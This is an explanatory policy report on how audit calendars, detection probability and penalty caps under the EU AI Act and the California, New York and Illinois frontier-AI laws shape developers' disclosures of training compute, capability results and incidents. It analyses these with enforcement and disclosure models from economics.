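# How Audit Timing and Enforcement Intensity Affect What AI Developers Disclose

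## What AI developers must disclose, and when it can be checked

Developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models have had legal duties to report on those models since August 2025, when the relevant part of the European Union's AI Act began to apply. California's law followed in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Depending on the law, a developer must tell a regulator or the public how much computation went into a model, which severe dangers it looked for, what its tests found, and which accidents have happened since. Almost all of this information comes from the developer, and checking it takes a regulator with legal powers or an auditor with access. In the EU and Illinois, the necessary powers or access begin a year after the first duties, on publicly known dates.

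Economists and accountants have long studied how firms behave if they know when an inspector will come and how thorough the inspection will be. AI developers became subject to inspection rules only recently, so there is little direct evidence about how they behave.

Suppose a developer knows that its yearly audit falls in March. In January it moves engineers onto the safety team, runs the tests it skipped in the autumn, and tightens a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. The auditors accurately report what they find. In May the engineers return to product work, and the developer loosens the filter because paying customers complained. The report describes March, but readers will probably take it to describe the whole year. Suppose the same developer also trained a new model the previous August and reported an amount of computation just under a legal threshold. Its preparations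 in January can't change how much computation it used in August, so an auditor who obtains the machine records may still find an undercount.

*Disclosure* means information that a developer gives to the public or a regulator. A developer may withhold information, provide it too late to be useful, or get it wrong. An *audit* is a check of a developer's reports or practices by someone other than the people who produced them, and it may cover a single day or a whole period. *Monitoring* is the repeated or continuous collection of evidence about a firm, between audits or instead of them. *Enforcement intensity* covers how often a regulator checks, how likely a check is to find a violation, and how large and certain the penalty is. A law can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another, and a large fine has little effect if nobody checks for violations.

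The *detection probability* of a false or missing report is the chance that someone discovers it. The *audit calendar* consists of the dates or intervals at which the audited firm can foresee checks. Between January and May, the developer in the example engaged in *window dressing*, which means temporarily changing conduct or accounts so that they look better on the date of measurement. *Self-reporting* means that a firm itself reports a violation or incident to the regulator, and many regulators reward it with a lower penalty.

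### The legal timetable

Whether a developer falls under these laws depends on size. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can serve many tasks, carries "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The three American laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Most of their duties apply only to a *large frontier developer*, one that trains models above that threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

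| From | Law | What the developer must do | Who can check, and how | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | Notify the Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP; keep technical documentation; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | The AI Office supervises, without power yet to compel answers | No fines before 2 August 2026 |
| 1 January 2026 | California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model; send summaries of internal-use risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies; report incidents within 15 days | No audit duty; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
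| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | Same duties as from August 2025 | The AI Office can demand information, evaluate models and request measures, including recall | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 1 January 2027 | New York RAISE Act | Much as in California, but a different summary schedule needs the regulator's agreement, and incident reports are due within 72 hours | No audit duty; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
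| 1 January 2027 | Illinois SB 315 | File a yearly disclosure statement; publish a report with each new model; send internal-use summaries; report incidents within 72 hours | No audit yet; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected disclosure statement |
| 2 August 2027 | EU AI Act | Bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance | As from August 2026 | As from August 2026 |
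| 1 January 2028 | Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year | The auditor, whose redacted report the developer must publish | As from January 2027 |

The first two EU dates come from the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for model providers, and the deadline for older models comes from Article 111(3) of the AI Act. For the twelve months between those first two dates, providers owed reports to a regulator that could not yet fine them. The Commission could already decide which models carry systemic risk. Its AI Office, which supervises providers, encouraged informal cooperation during training and expected providers to volunteer information. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office can also send a *request for information*, a formal demand for documents or answers. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, a provider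 can be fined just for refusing a request, so the Office can penalize a provider even if it has not established the violation it suspects.

These requests follow no fixed schedule, and some providers should expect more of them than others. The EU has a code of practice, a detailed set of commitments that providers can sign to show compliance. The European Commission intends to focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Providers that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models throughout a model's life. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter and names Meta as a company that declined. A provider can therefore affect the intensity of enforcement it faces by choosing whether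 to sign.

California sets no schedule for audits of AI developers and doesn't require anyone to visit them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted statute in a database of AI laws, requires developers to publish and transmit information, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and allows only the Attorney General to seek a civil penalty. The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, which makes an honest miscalculation hard to punish.

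Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their own models inside the company, by default every three months. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot compare them with anything. A developer may specify "another reasonable schedule" by telling the Office in writing, without needing its consent. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a developer request a different schedule, but the state's new AI office must agree to it. Illinois returns to California's wording, which lets the developer specify the schedule, and requires agreement with its emergency management agency only on the written updates.

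Deadlines for reporting incidents differ in length and in when they start to run. California allows 15 days from discovery of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company gains less by delaying its own conclusion. The EU code sets the deadline according to the harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

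Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this yearly audit as the law's step beyond California and New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large frontier developer to hire the auditor itself, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

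The Act does not set a month for the audit, so the developer and its auditor choose one. It also does not specify whether the auditor must examine the whole preceding year or may examine only the company as it stands during the visit. The Act leaves this to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which it does not define. Whether yearly audits are too predictable depends heavily on how much of the year auditors examine.

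The audit is also narrow. By METR's reading, the auditor checks whether the developer wrote and followed its framework and published the required reports, but does not have to judge whether the models are safe. No audit is required until 2028, but reports on new models appear to be due from 1 January 2027, because the Act gives no later start date for them.

The EU's maximum penalty is much higher than the states'. For a company with $500 million in revenue, which only just qualifies as a large frontier developer, a first violation costs at most 0.2% of a year's revenue in any of the three states. The EU's maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it rises with turnover above €500 million and reaches €300 million for a provider with a turnover of €10 billion. State penalties apply per violation and could add up, but a developer with $5 billion in revenue would need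 150 violations in California, or about 50 in New York or Illinois, to risk the roughly $150 million it could be fined in the EU.

In 2026, New York's legislature repealed the version of the RAISE Act it had passed in 2025 and replaced it with one closer to California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published on 22 October, describes all three state laws as enacted. The next scheduled opportunity for change is in California, where the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions that determine who is covered.

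### How a compute figure is made

Developers rarely count operations one by one. For the kind of model behind today's chatbots there is a standard approximation. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust every parameter, at about twice the cost, or four more operations. The total comes to about six operations per parameter per token:

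training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and for those N is the part in use. Putting in the full number would overstate the result.

For a model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10^25. This covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage. Before release, developers also fine-tune the model on selected examples and train it by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. If this later work, called post-training, adds 10%, the total rises to 1.056 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold. Any addition above about 4.2% would be enough. The same model can therefore fall below or above the threshold depending on whether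 post-training is counted.

Developers used to make that decision themselves. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run. The new laws specify which compute to count. The EU counts compute across all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and the American statutes count the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. So a provider that reported 9.6 × 10^24 to the Commission for the model above would be wrong.

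Synthetic data is a harder case. Developers often train one model on text written by another. Generating text needs only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter per token, so a 200-billion-parameter model that writes 1.5 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding this to the example's pre-training compute gives 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold before any fine-tuning. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the EU count includes compute used to generate synthetic data. The state statutes do not mention it, so a developer close to 10^26 FLOP could argue that generating data is not part of "the original training run", and a court would have to decide.

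Distillation, in which a large "teacher" model helps to train a smaller and cheaper one, raises a similar problem. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the EU attributes the original model's compute to distilled versions and to quantised ones, which store the same parameters with less precision. The American texts refer to modifications to "a preceding foundation model", which fits fine-tuning well. It is unclear whether this wording covers a new, smaller model that has only learned from a teacher's answers.

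*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to show how much a narrow count can omit. Its developer put the direct cost at under $6 million, excluding the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned. The paper, by researchers at MIT, Stanford and the Future of Life Institute, recommends that regulators count everything a developer spends on a project, including dataset creation and abandoned training runs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended in 2024 that developers count only end-to-end training and exclude discarded branches. The state statutes do not mention abandoned runs.

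A full count is also difficult because companies do research that contributes to several models at once, and Casper and colleagues concede that grey areas will remain. They would exempt work whose only purpose is to reduce risk to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, because a developer should not cross a threshold by making its model safer. If three fifths of the post-training in the example went into refusals, excluding it would lower the total from 1.056 × 10^25 to 9.98 × 10^24, under the threshold again. The American wording covers "any subsequent fine-tuning" and allows no such deduction, though the European test of intended capability gain may allow one. Since the line between safety training and ordinary improvement is blurred, Casper and colleagues would allow the deduction only with a written justification that an auditor can examine.

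In the EU, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than one third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The American statutes set no such fraction.

An auditor can also estimate the figure from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reached in practice, and the running time. Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% for 2.4 million seconds (about 28 days), perform 9.6 × 10^24 operations, the same as in the example. At 42% they pass 10^25. Small changes in assumptions matter when an estimate is this close to a threshold, and neither the Californian nor the Illinois statute prescribes a method or a margin of error. The hardware estimate is still useful to an auditor because it draws on different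 records from those behind the developer's own formula.

Outsiders will seldom see the compute figure itself. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a provider in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, and must include the estimate and the method behind it. In the three states, compute only determines whether the requirements apply. The reports that developers must publish with a new model cover items such as its release date, languages, intended uses and risk assessments, but need not include a compute figure.

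The most consequential error is therefore likely to be a report that is never filed. A developer whose count comes out just below 10^26 operations files nothing, and in Illinois it also doesn't hire the auditor who might have checked the count. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission apply the stricter rules to a model below its threshold. California's legislators seem to have seen the problem too, since they require the Department of Technology to consider in its yearly recommendations whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

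### How a capability result is made

A capability result is a statement about what a model can do, for instance that it solves 30% of a set of hacking exercises. The result can change depending on which version of the model was tested, who tested it, how much effort they put in, and when.

The version comes first because "the model" is usually a family of versions: the raw product of pre-training, a fine-tuned version, often an internal version with few safeguards that follows almost any instruction, and the public version with its filters. The public version may refuse a dangerous question that the internal version answers in full. Testing the public version shows what an ordinary user will encounter, but it is a poor guide to what someone could get from the model by stealing it or bypassing the filters. For this reason, according to METR's description of the EU code, the access evaluators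 should have may include versions with minimal safeguards, as well as the model's written reasoning and internal numerical states, so far as security permits.

Models also change after release. The state laws require a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. A developer could release a series of small updates without considering any of them substantial, and the published results would still describe the first version.

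Testing effort matters because a model can fail a test either because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out. Better instructions, access to tools such as a web browser, more time to reason and more attempts all tend to raise scores. Suppose a model solves a task one time in ten. A tester who allows one attempt will most likely record a failure, while a tester who allows ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of seeing at least one success. The two can reach opposite conclusions even if both report honestly. A developer that hopes for a low score on a dangerous skill can therefore make one more likely by testing briefly, without falsifying anything.

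The EU code recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days with a model before release, along with adequate computing power, staff and engineering support. The state laws contain no comparable standard. They require a developer to summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part, but leave the level of testing effort to the developer's own framework. The scoring method also matters. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow, or only seem to because testers mark answers as simply right or wrong. A developer that chooses the scoring method has some influence over when a model seems to reach a dangerous level of ability.

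A test from release day can understate what a model does six months later, even if the model hasn't changed, because users and researchers keep finding better prompts and tools. Under the code, developers should generally bring in independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months after that for their most capable models. A new model that counts as similarly safe or safer than an earlier one does not need an outside evaluation. The American laws require a report before or at deployment, but no later test of an unmodified model. A report that was accurate when published can therefore be out of date by the time an Illinois auditor reads it.

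### What a later audit can still find

Compute figures, capability results and the other things an auditor might check differ in how well they survive over time. A *lasting trace* is evidence of past conduct that a later audit can still find. The date of the audit matters less when conduct leaves such a trace. Otherwise, the auditor sees the company only as it is during the visit, and a company that knows the date can prepare.

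Training a model leaves many records. The training software logs the time, the size of the model, the number of tokens processed and the progress at each step. The data centre records which chips ran each job and for how long. The developer also has electricity bills and, if it rented the machines, invoices from a cloud company. These records can be checked against one another. A developer that wanted to hide a fifth of a training run would have to alter its own logs and then explain why they don't match the invoices and the power consumption. The law-journal article on compute thresholds lists the ability to verify compute after training as one advantage of basing regulation on it. Casper and his co-authors add that spending can be used as a substitute measure when compute is hard to determine. For example, a developer that buys answers from another company's model knows what it paid for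 them, even though it may not know how many operations they took.

The statutes do little to make developers preserve evidence of a training run. California and Illinois require a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years. Illinois also requires the developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Neither statute requires anyone to keep training logs or chip records. A developer could delete the logs of an August run in December, as routine housekeeping, and leave an auditor in March with only the summary figure. Invoices and other records held by a third party are safer because the developer cannot delete them alone.

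Anyone can also check publication dates years later, as long as somebody saved the pages. If a developer released a model in June and published its report in July, they can work out the delay from those copies.

A company can temporarily improve its staffing, testing routines and safeguards for an audit. It can assign people to a safety team for a quarter and then reassign them. It can run its full set of tests before the audit and a shortened set for the rest of the year. It can tighten filters, slow down releases and hold the meetings that its framework prescribes, then let all of this lapse. Such changes cost little compared with retraining a model and are easy to reverse. They also affect much of what the Illinois audit covers, because the auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out its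 framework.

Monitoring and record-keeping can make reversible changes detectable in a later check. A filter is easy to switch off, but if the company's systems record every change to it, an auditor can see from the record that it was strict from January to May and lax before and after. Personnel records show when engineers changed teams. Test results carry dates, so an auditor who asks for the complete series instead of the latest result can see a gap between September and December. If the developer has stored a copy of an earlier version, an auditor can test it again, though this takes more effort than the developer put in. What an auditor can find depends largely on whether the developer controls the records and whether the auditor has the right to request them. In Illinois the auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, which probably includes change records and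 old test results if they exist.

Employees are also a source of evidence, since the people who ran the shortened tests in the autumn will remember them in March. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish staff responsible for handling safety incidents who report a violation of the law to the authorities, and both states require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Employees can provide this evidence whatever the audit date, but only if they are willing to come forward.

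## Formal models of enforcement intensity and honest reporting

An audit's chance of exposing a false report depends partly on which logs, invoices and witnesses are still available. Whether that chance changes what a developer reports depends on what the developer gains by misreporting and what it loses if caught. Economists have modelled this choice since the 1960s, mostly with burglars, speeding drivers and polluters in mind. They disagree on points that matter for AI laws, including whether a higher fine makes firms more honest. They disagree largely because they make different assumptions about who moves first and what each side knows.

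### Gains, fines and the chance of discovery

Much of the theory starts from an essay that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that essay, treats an offence as a choice like any other. A person commits it if the expected utility is higher than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If the offence brings an income Y, and conviction has probability p and costs f, the expected utility is

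p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U measures how much the offender values each amount. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this reduces to a simple rule. With g as the gain from misreporting, F as the penalty and p as the probability that the company is found out and penalised, it reports honestly when

p × F ≥ g

Suppose a provider with a turnover of €10 billion would gain €30 million by falsely reporting a compute figure just under the EU threshold, because it would avoid some testing and a delayed release. The maximum fine for a provider of that size is €300 million, so a 10% chance of detection is enough to offset the gain. The AI Office could reach 10% by auditing one provider in five, if each audit had a 50% chance of finding the false figure. But the Office can impose less than the maximum. If the provider expects a fine of €60 million, the required probability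 rises to 50%, and if it expects less than €30 million, even certain detection won't deter it.

The American ceilings are too low to deter a single violation for most gains worth having. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so to offset a gain of $30 million, a court would have to count 30 violations if discovery were certain, or 300 if the probability of discovery were 10%. In New York and Illinois, where each violation after the first can cost $3 million, the numbers are 11 and 101. How courts count violations could matter more than the size of the ceiling, since a developer that repeats one false figure in several documents may have committed one violation or several.

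Damage to reputation can add to the deterrent effect of a fine. If discovery also costs the developer customers worth R, the condition becomes p × (F + R) ≥ g. With a fine of $1 million, a gain of $30 million and a detection probability of 10%, R would have to be at least $299 million. A large company whose customers care about its honesty could lose that much, but only if they find out and then leave.

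A flat maximum penalty also does little to limit the size of a lie. The maximum is the same whether a developer leaves out 5% of its compute or 50%, so only the greater chance of discovery discourages the larger omission. Small omissions are hard to catch because hardware estimates are imprecise.

Taken alone, Becker's condition implies that any gain would have made misreporting worthwhile during the first year of the EU's rules, when there were no fines. Providers still had reasons to be careful, because a figure filed that year could remain on file when the AI Office received its powers, and changing it later might have drawn attention.

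Becker also compared raising the probability of punishment with raising its size. A 10% chance of losing €300 million and a 20% chance of losing €150 million both cost €30 million on average. The rare, large fine deters a risk-averse company more, while the frequent, smaller one deters a risk-seeking company more. Judges and lawyers commonly believe that making punishment more certain deters better than making it more severe, which in Becker's model implies that offenders seek risk. He cited studies of seven felonies that suggested the same. We can't infer much about large companies from felons, but a start-up that will soon run out of money might well seek risk, because it can't lose more than it has.

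If offenders are risk-neutral or risk-averse, the cheapest policy in Becker's model is to check very rarely and fine very heavily, because checks use up resources while fines only transfer money. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is severe, which could undermine this policy. The AI laws rule it out by capping fines. Once fines reach the cap, a regulator can increase deterrence only by making discovery or punishment more likely.

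### When the regulator also chooses

Becker's condition takes the detection probability as given. But a regulator decides whom to audit, and has little reason to spend money auditing companies it believes are honest. The *inspection game* models a company and a regulator that each choose with the other's choice in mind.

Suppose the provider gains €30 million from a false report and faces a fine of €300 million. An audit costs €1 million and has an even chance of finding the false report. A false report that nobody finds does €20 million of harm to the public, and finding it prevents all of that harm. The regulator does not count fines as income. On average, in millions of euros, the two sides then get:

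| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Provider misreports | Provider −120, regulator −11 | Provider +30, regulator −20 |
| Provider reports honestly | Provider 0, regulator −1 | Provider 0, regulator 0 |

No cell in the table is stable. If the regulator always audits, the provider reports honestly, which makes the audits a waste of money. If the regulator then stops auditing, the provider misreports, and audits become worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

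Let q be the probability of an audit and s the chance that an audit finds a false report. The provider is indifferent when its gain equals its expected fine, g = q × s × F, which gives

q = g / (s × F) = 30 / (0.5 × 300) = 20%

Let m be the probability that the provider misreports, c the cost of an audit and b the harm that finding a false report prevents. The regulator is indifferent when an audit's cost equals its expected benefit, c = m × s × b, which gives

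m = c / (s × b) = 1 / (0.5 × 20) = 10%

The fine F appears only in the formula for the audit rate. If the legislature doubles the fine to €600 million, the audit rate falls from 20% to 10% and the provider misreports as often as before.

Just after the fine increases, the regulator still audits at 20%, so the provider's expected fine is €60 million against a gain of €30 million, and it stops misreporting. The regulator then finds no violations and moves its staff to other work. When the audit rate drops below 10%, misreporting becomes profitable again. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, derived this result for drivers and the police and extended it to regulated industries. He used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating an inspector's behaviour as having a fixed probability, after the castaway who believes he is alone on his island.

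In Tsebelis's model, rewarding good behaviour has the same effect as punishing bad behaviour, because the police enforce less and drivers speed as often as before. The Commission's promise to take a provider's commitments under the EU code into account when setting fines is a reward of this kind. On his reasoning, misreporting falls when audits cost the regulator less or detect more false reports. In the example, halving the cost of an audit halves the misreporting rate to 5%, as does raising the chance of finding a false report from 50% to 100%. A rule that made developers keep training logs and chip records would probably lower audit costs and improve detection, and so reduce misreporting more than a larger fine would.

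Tsebelis argued that the result does not need perfectly rational players, since people who copy whatever worked best last time drift toward the same probabilities. His empirical support, a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, was weaker. The review found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime, which is compatible with his theory, as he said, but also with poor data.

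In *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) showed that even when both sides move at once, the result holds only for a limited set of choices and for sufficiently small changes in payoffs. The AI laws show why the size of the change matters. With a gain of €30 million and audits that find half of all false reports, a fine below €60 million cannot deter anyone, so the provider always misreports. Raising the fine from €1 million to €3 million therefore changes nothing. Raising it from €1 million to €100 million cuts misreporting from 100% to 10%, and any further increase only reduces the number of audits. The paradox therefore applies to a law whose fines are already high, such as the EU's, but not to a $1 million ceiling set against a $30 million gain.

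Their other objection is that incentives matter again if the policy-maker moves first. Suppose the regulator announces that it will audit 21% of providers and is certain to do so. The provider then compares a gain of €30 million with an expected fine of €31.5 million and reports honestly. Misreporting falls to zero, and audits cost the regulator €210,000 per provider. Without the announcement, the regulator lost €2 million per provider in audits and undiscovered harm. Doubling the fine helps here too, because the regulator can announce audits of about 11% of providers instead of 21% and still get honest reports.

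Tsebelis argued that his equilibrium survives even when the police move first, because police who choose a rate high enough to stop speeding will want to lower it once the speeding stops. That is true if the police can change their minds, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether the inspector can commit to a rate. In their survey of the field, *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) treat an inspector's announced and binding strategy as a natural part of the theory. In practice, such a commitment is hard to keep because audits in a successful programme find nothing, and a finance ministry may see no reason to keep paying for them.

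A statute can make the promise on the regulator's behalf. Illinois requires an audit every year, even if the previous one found nothing. The auditor still chooses how hard to look, however, and may look less hard when expecting to find nothing. The inspection game is then about the audit's thoroughness instead of its frequency. The AI Office has made no such promise. It may request information whenever it likes, which is closer to the game Tsebelis analysed. Its staff and budget probably change slowly enough, though, for a higher fine to improve reporting for some time.

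Higher rewards for inspectors also change the regulator's incentives, but they can increase violations. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) shows this in a model where the inspector moves first. An inspector who earns a bonus for each violation found may prefer an audit rate slightly too low to deter violations, because deterring everyone would eliminate the bonuses.

All of this concerns false reports, which someone has to discover, but anyone can see when a developer has released a model without publishing the report the law requires. *Commitment versus Flexibility* analyses games in which the offender moves first and the enforcer responds after seeing the offence. In such cases the audit rate is irrelevant. The developer has to guess whether the Attorney General will think the case worth a lawsuit, and if a lawsuit seems unlikely, it can openly withhold the report.

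### What a confession should cost

A company usually learns of its own violations before the regulator does. Malik (1993), in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution*, and Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added this possibility to models of enforcement. The company chooses between staying silent, which costs p × F on average, and coming forward, which costs a reduced penalty r for certain. If it cares only about average cost, it comes forward when

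r ≤ p × F

In the European example, a company that faces a 10% chance of detection and a €300 million fine will report itself only if the reduced penalty is no more than €30 million. With a $1 million maximum penalty and the same chance of detection, that limit falls to $100,000.

Setting r too low can make a violation profitable even for a company that confesses. If the regulator asks only €10 million from companies that confess, a provider that gains €30 million from a false report can misreport, confess and end up €20 million ahead. To deter the violation, r must be at least as large as the gain g, and to bring about a confession it must be no larger than p × F. Both are possible only if g ≤ p × F, which is Becker's condition again. So allowing self-reporting does not fix a law whose fines are too low to deter violations. A smaller penalty is less of a problem when the violation was an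 accident, because the company did not choose it with the discount in mind.

Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. The enforcer saves money because it doesn't have to search for companies that report. Companies also bear less risk, because they pay a known amount instead of facing a small chance of a very large penalty. A company that dislikes risk would therefore pay somewhat more than the expected penalty, p × F, to report. The enforcer must still look for companies that stay silent. If it relies on self-reports alone, p falls toward zero, and so does the highest penalty that any company will volunteer to pay.

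Publicity makes confession more expensive. Suppose the public always learns of a confession, and the news costs the company €20 million in business whether it comes from the company or from an investigator. Silence then has an expected cost of 10% of €320 million, or €32 million, while confession costs €20 million plus r. The highest reduced penalty at which the company would still confess drops from €30 million to €12 million. If the reputational loss is above about €33 million, the company stays silent even if the regulator waives the penalty altogether. Confidential reporting would solve this for the regulator, but the public would not learn what the company confessed.

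The timing of audits also matters. If the company knows that an audit in March has a 50% chance of finding the violation, the highest penalty it would accept for self-reporting rises from €30 million to €150 million as March approaches. As long as a reduced penalty remains available, the company can wait until the last moment and hope that something changes. Deadlines, such as the 72-hour and 15-day limits for incident reports, remove that option. Incident reporting is not a pure case of self-reporting, though, because an incident need not be a violation. The developer weighs the penalty for not filing a report against the lawsuits and bad press that the report might bring.

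### Auditing past violators more often

Many firms comply with environmental law even though the fines are often too small to satisfy Becker's condition. Heyes and Rickman (1999) write in *Regulatory dealing* that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it sees, and that the expected penalty when it does is small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms still comply a good part of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Harrington (1988), who offered an explanation in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*.

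In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups by their record. It inspects the lenient group rarely, and it inspects the strict group often and imposes higher fines on it. A firm that fails an inspection moves to the strict group and can return by passing an inspection there. The threat of being moved to the strict group therefore acts as an additional penalty, which the legal maximum fine doesn't limit.

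For example, honest reporting might cost a developer €10 million a year. The regulator checks developers in the lenient group with 20% probability, and after a first violation it only issues a warning and moves the developer to the strict group. There, it checks with 40% probability and fines violators €20 million. The expected fine in the strict group is €8 million, less than the €10 million cost of honest reporting, so a developer that considered only the current year would misreport in both groups.

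A developer that looks further ahead has a reason to be honest in the strict group. If it values a euro next year at 90 cents today, being in the lenient group is worth about €15.6 million more to it than being in the strict one. Honesty gives it a 40% chance of returning to the lenient group next year, which is worth about €5.6 million today. Honesty also avoids a fine of €8 million, so its total benefit is €13.6 million, against a cost of €10 million. The developer therefore reports honestly in the strict group and misreports in the lenient one. On average it is in the strict group, and so honest, a third of the time, and it never pays a fine. If the regulator spread the same number of checks evenly, at about 27% a year, the expected fine would be €5.3 million, less than the cost of honesty, and the developer would never be honest.

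The result depends on the regulator knowing a good deal about firms. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, which has the same main title as Harrington's paper, pointed out that Harrington assumed identical firms with known compliance costs. Raymond showed that Harrington's results need not hold without those assumptions. In the example, a developer for which honesty costs €20 million would misreport in both groups. AI regulators deal with very few large developers and can study each of them, but much of the cost of honest reporting comes from delayed releases, and only the developer can estimate that cost well.

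In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) put participants in a laboratory version of the two groups. Compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts, and a simple model of players with limited rationality accounted for the difference. Heyes and Rickman doubt that compliance history fully explains the EPA's record. In their model, the agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere, so enforcement that looks weak may be part of a bargain.

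American AI laws make little use of a firm's history. New York and Illinois raise the maximum fine after a first violation, but neither checks violators more often, and in Illinois every firm has the same yearly audit. Providers that refuse to sign the EU code of practice may face closer scrutiny, like firms in Harrington's strict group, but this can happen even if they have never broken a rule.

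### Why silence is sometimes bad news

Developers also publish information that no law requires. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) explain why a firm might do this even when its news is mediocre.

Suppose an AI model's reliability is equally likely to be any score from 0 to 100. Customers pay according to the score they expect, publishing costs nothing, and a published score cannot be false. If no developer published, customers would expect a score of 50. Developers with scores above 50 would then publish, and customers would know that the remaining scores lie between 0 and 50, with an average of 25. Developers with scores above 25 would publish next. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until every developer with a score above 0 has published. Customers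 should therefore assume that a developer who doesn't publish has a score of 0.

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) showed that disclosure remains incomplete if publishing is costly. If publishing costs a developer the equivalent of ten points, for instance because competitors learn from the results, only those with scores above 20 publish. At exactly 20, publishing brings 20 − 10 = 10, and silence also brings 10, the average of the silent group. A customer who sees no score can infer only that it is below 20.

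Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered customers who are not sure that the firm has anything to disclose. If customers think there is an 80% chance that a developer has run the test, a developer with a score below about 31 can hide among those that never tested. At 50%, the limit rises to about 41, so developers can hide more bad results when customers expect less testing. A law that required developers to test, with an auditor to confirm that they had, would remove the excuse of not having tested, even if it did not require anyone to publish the score.

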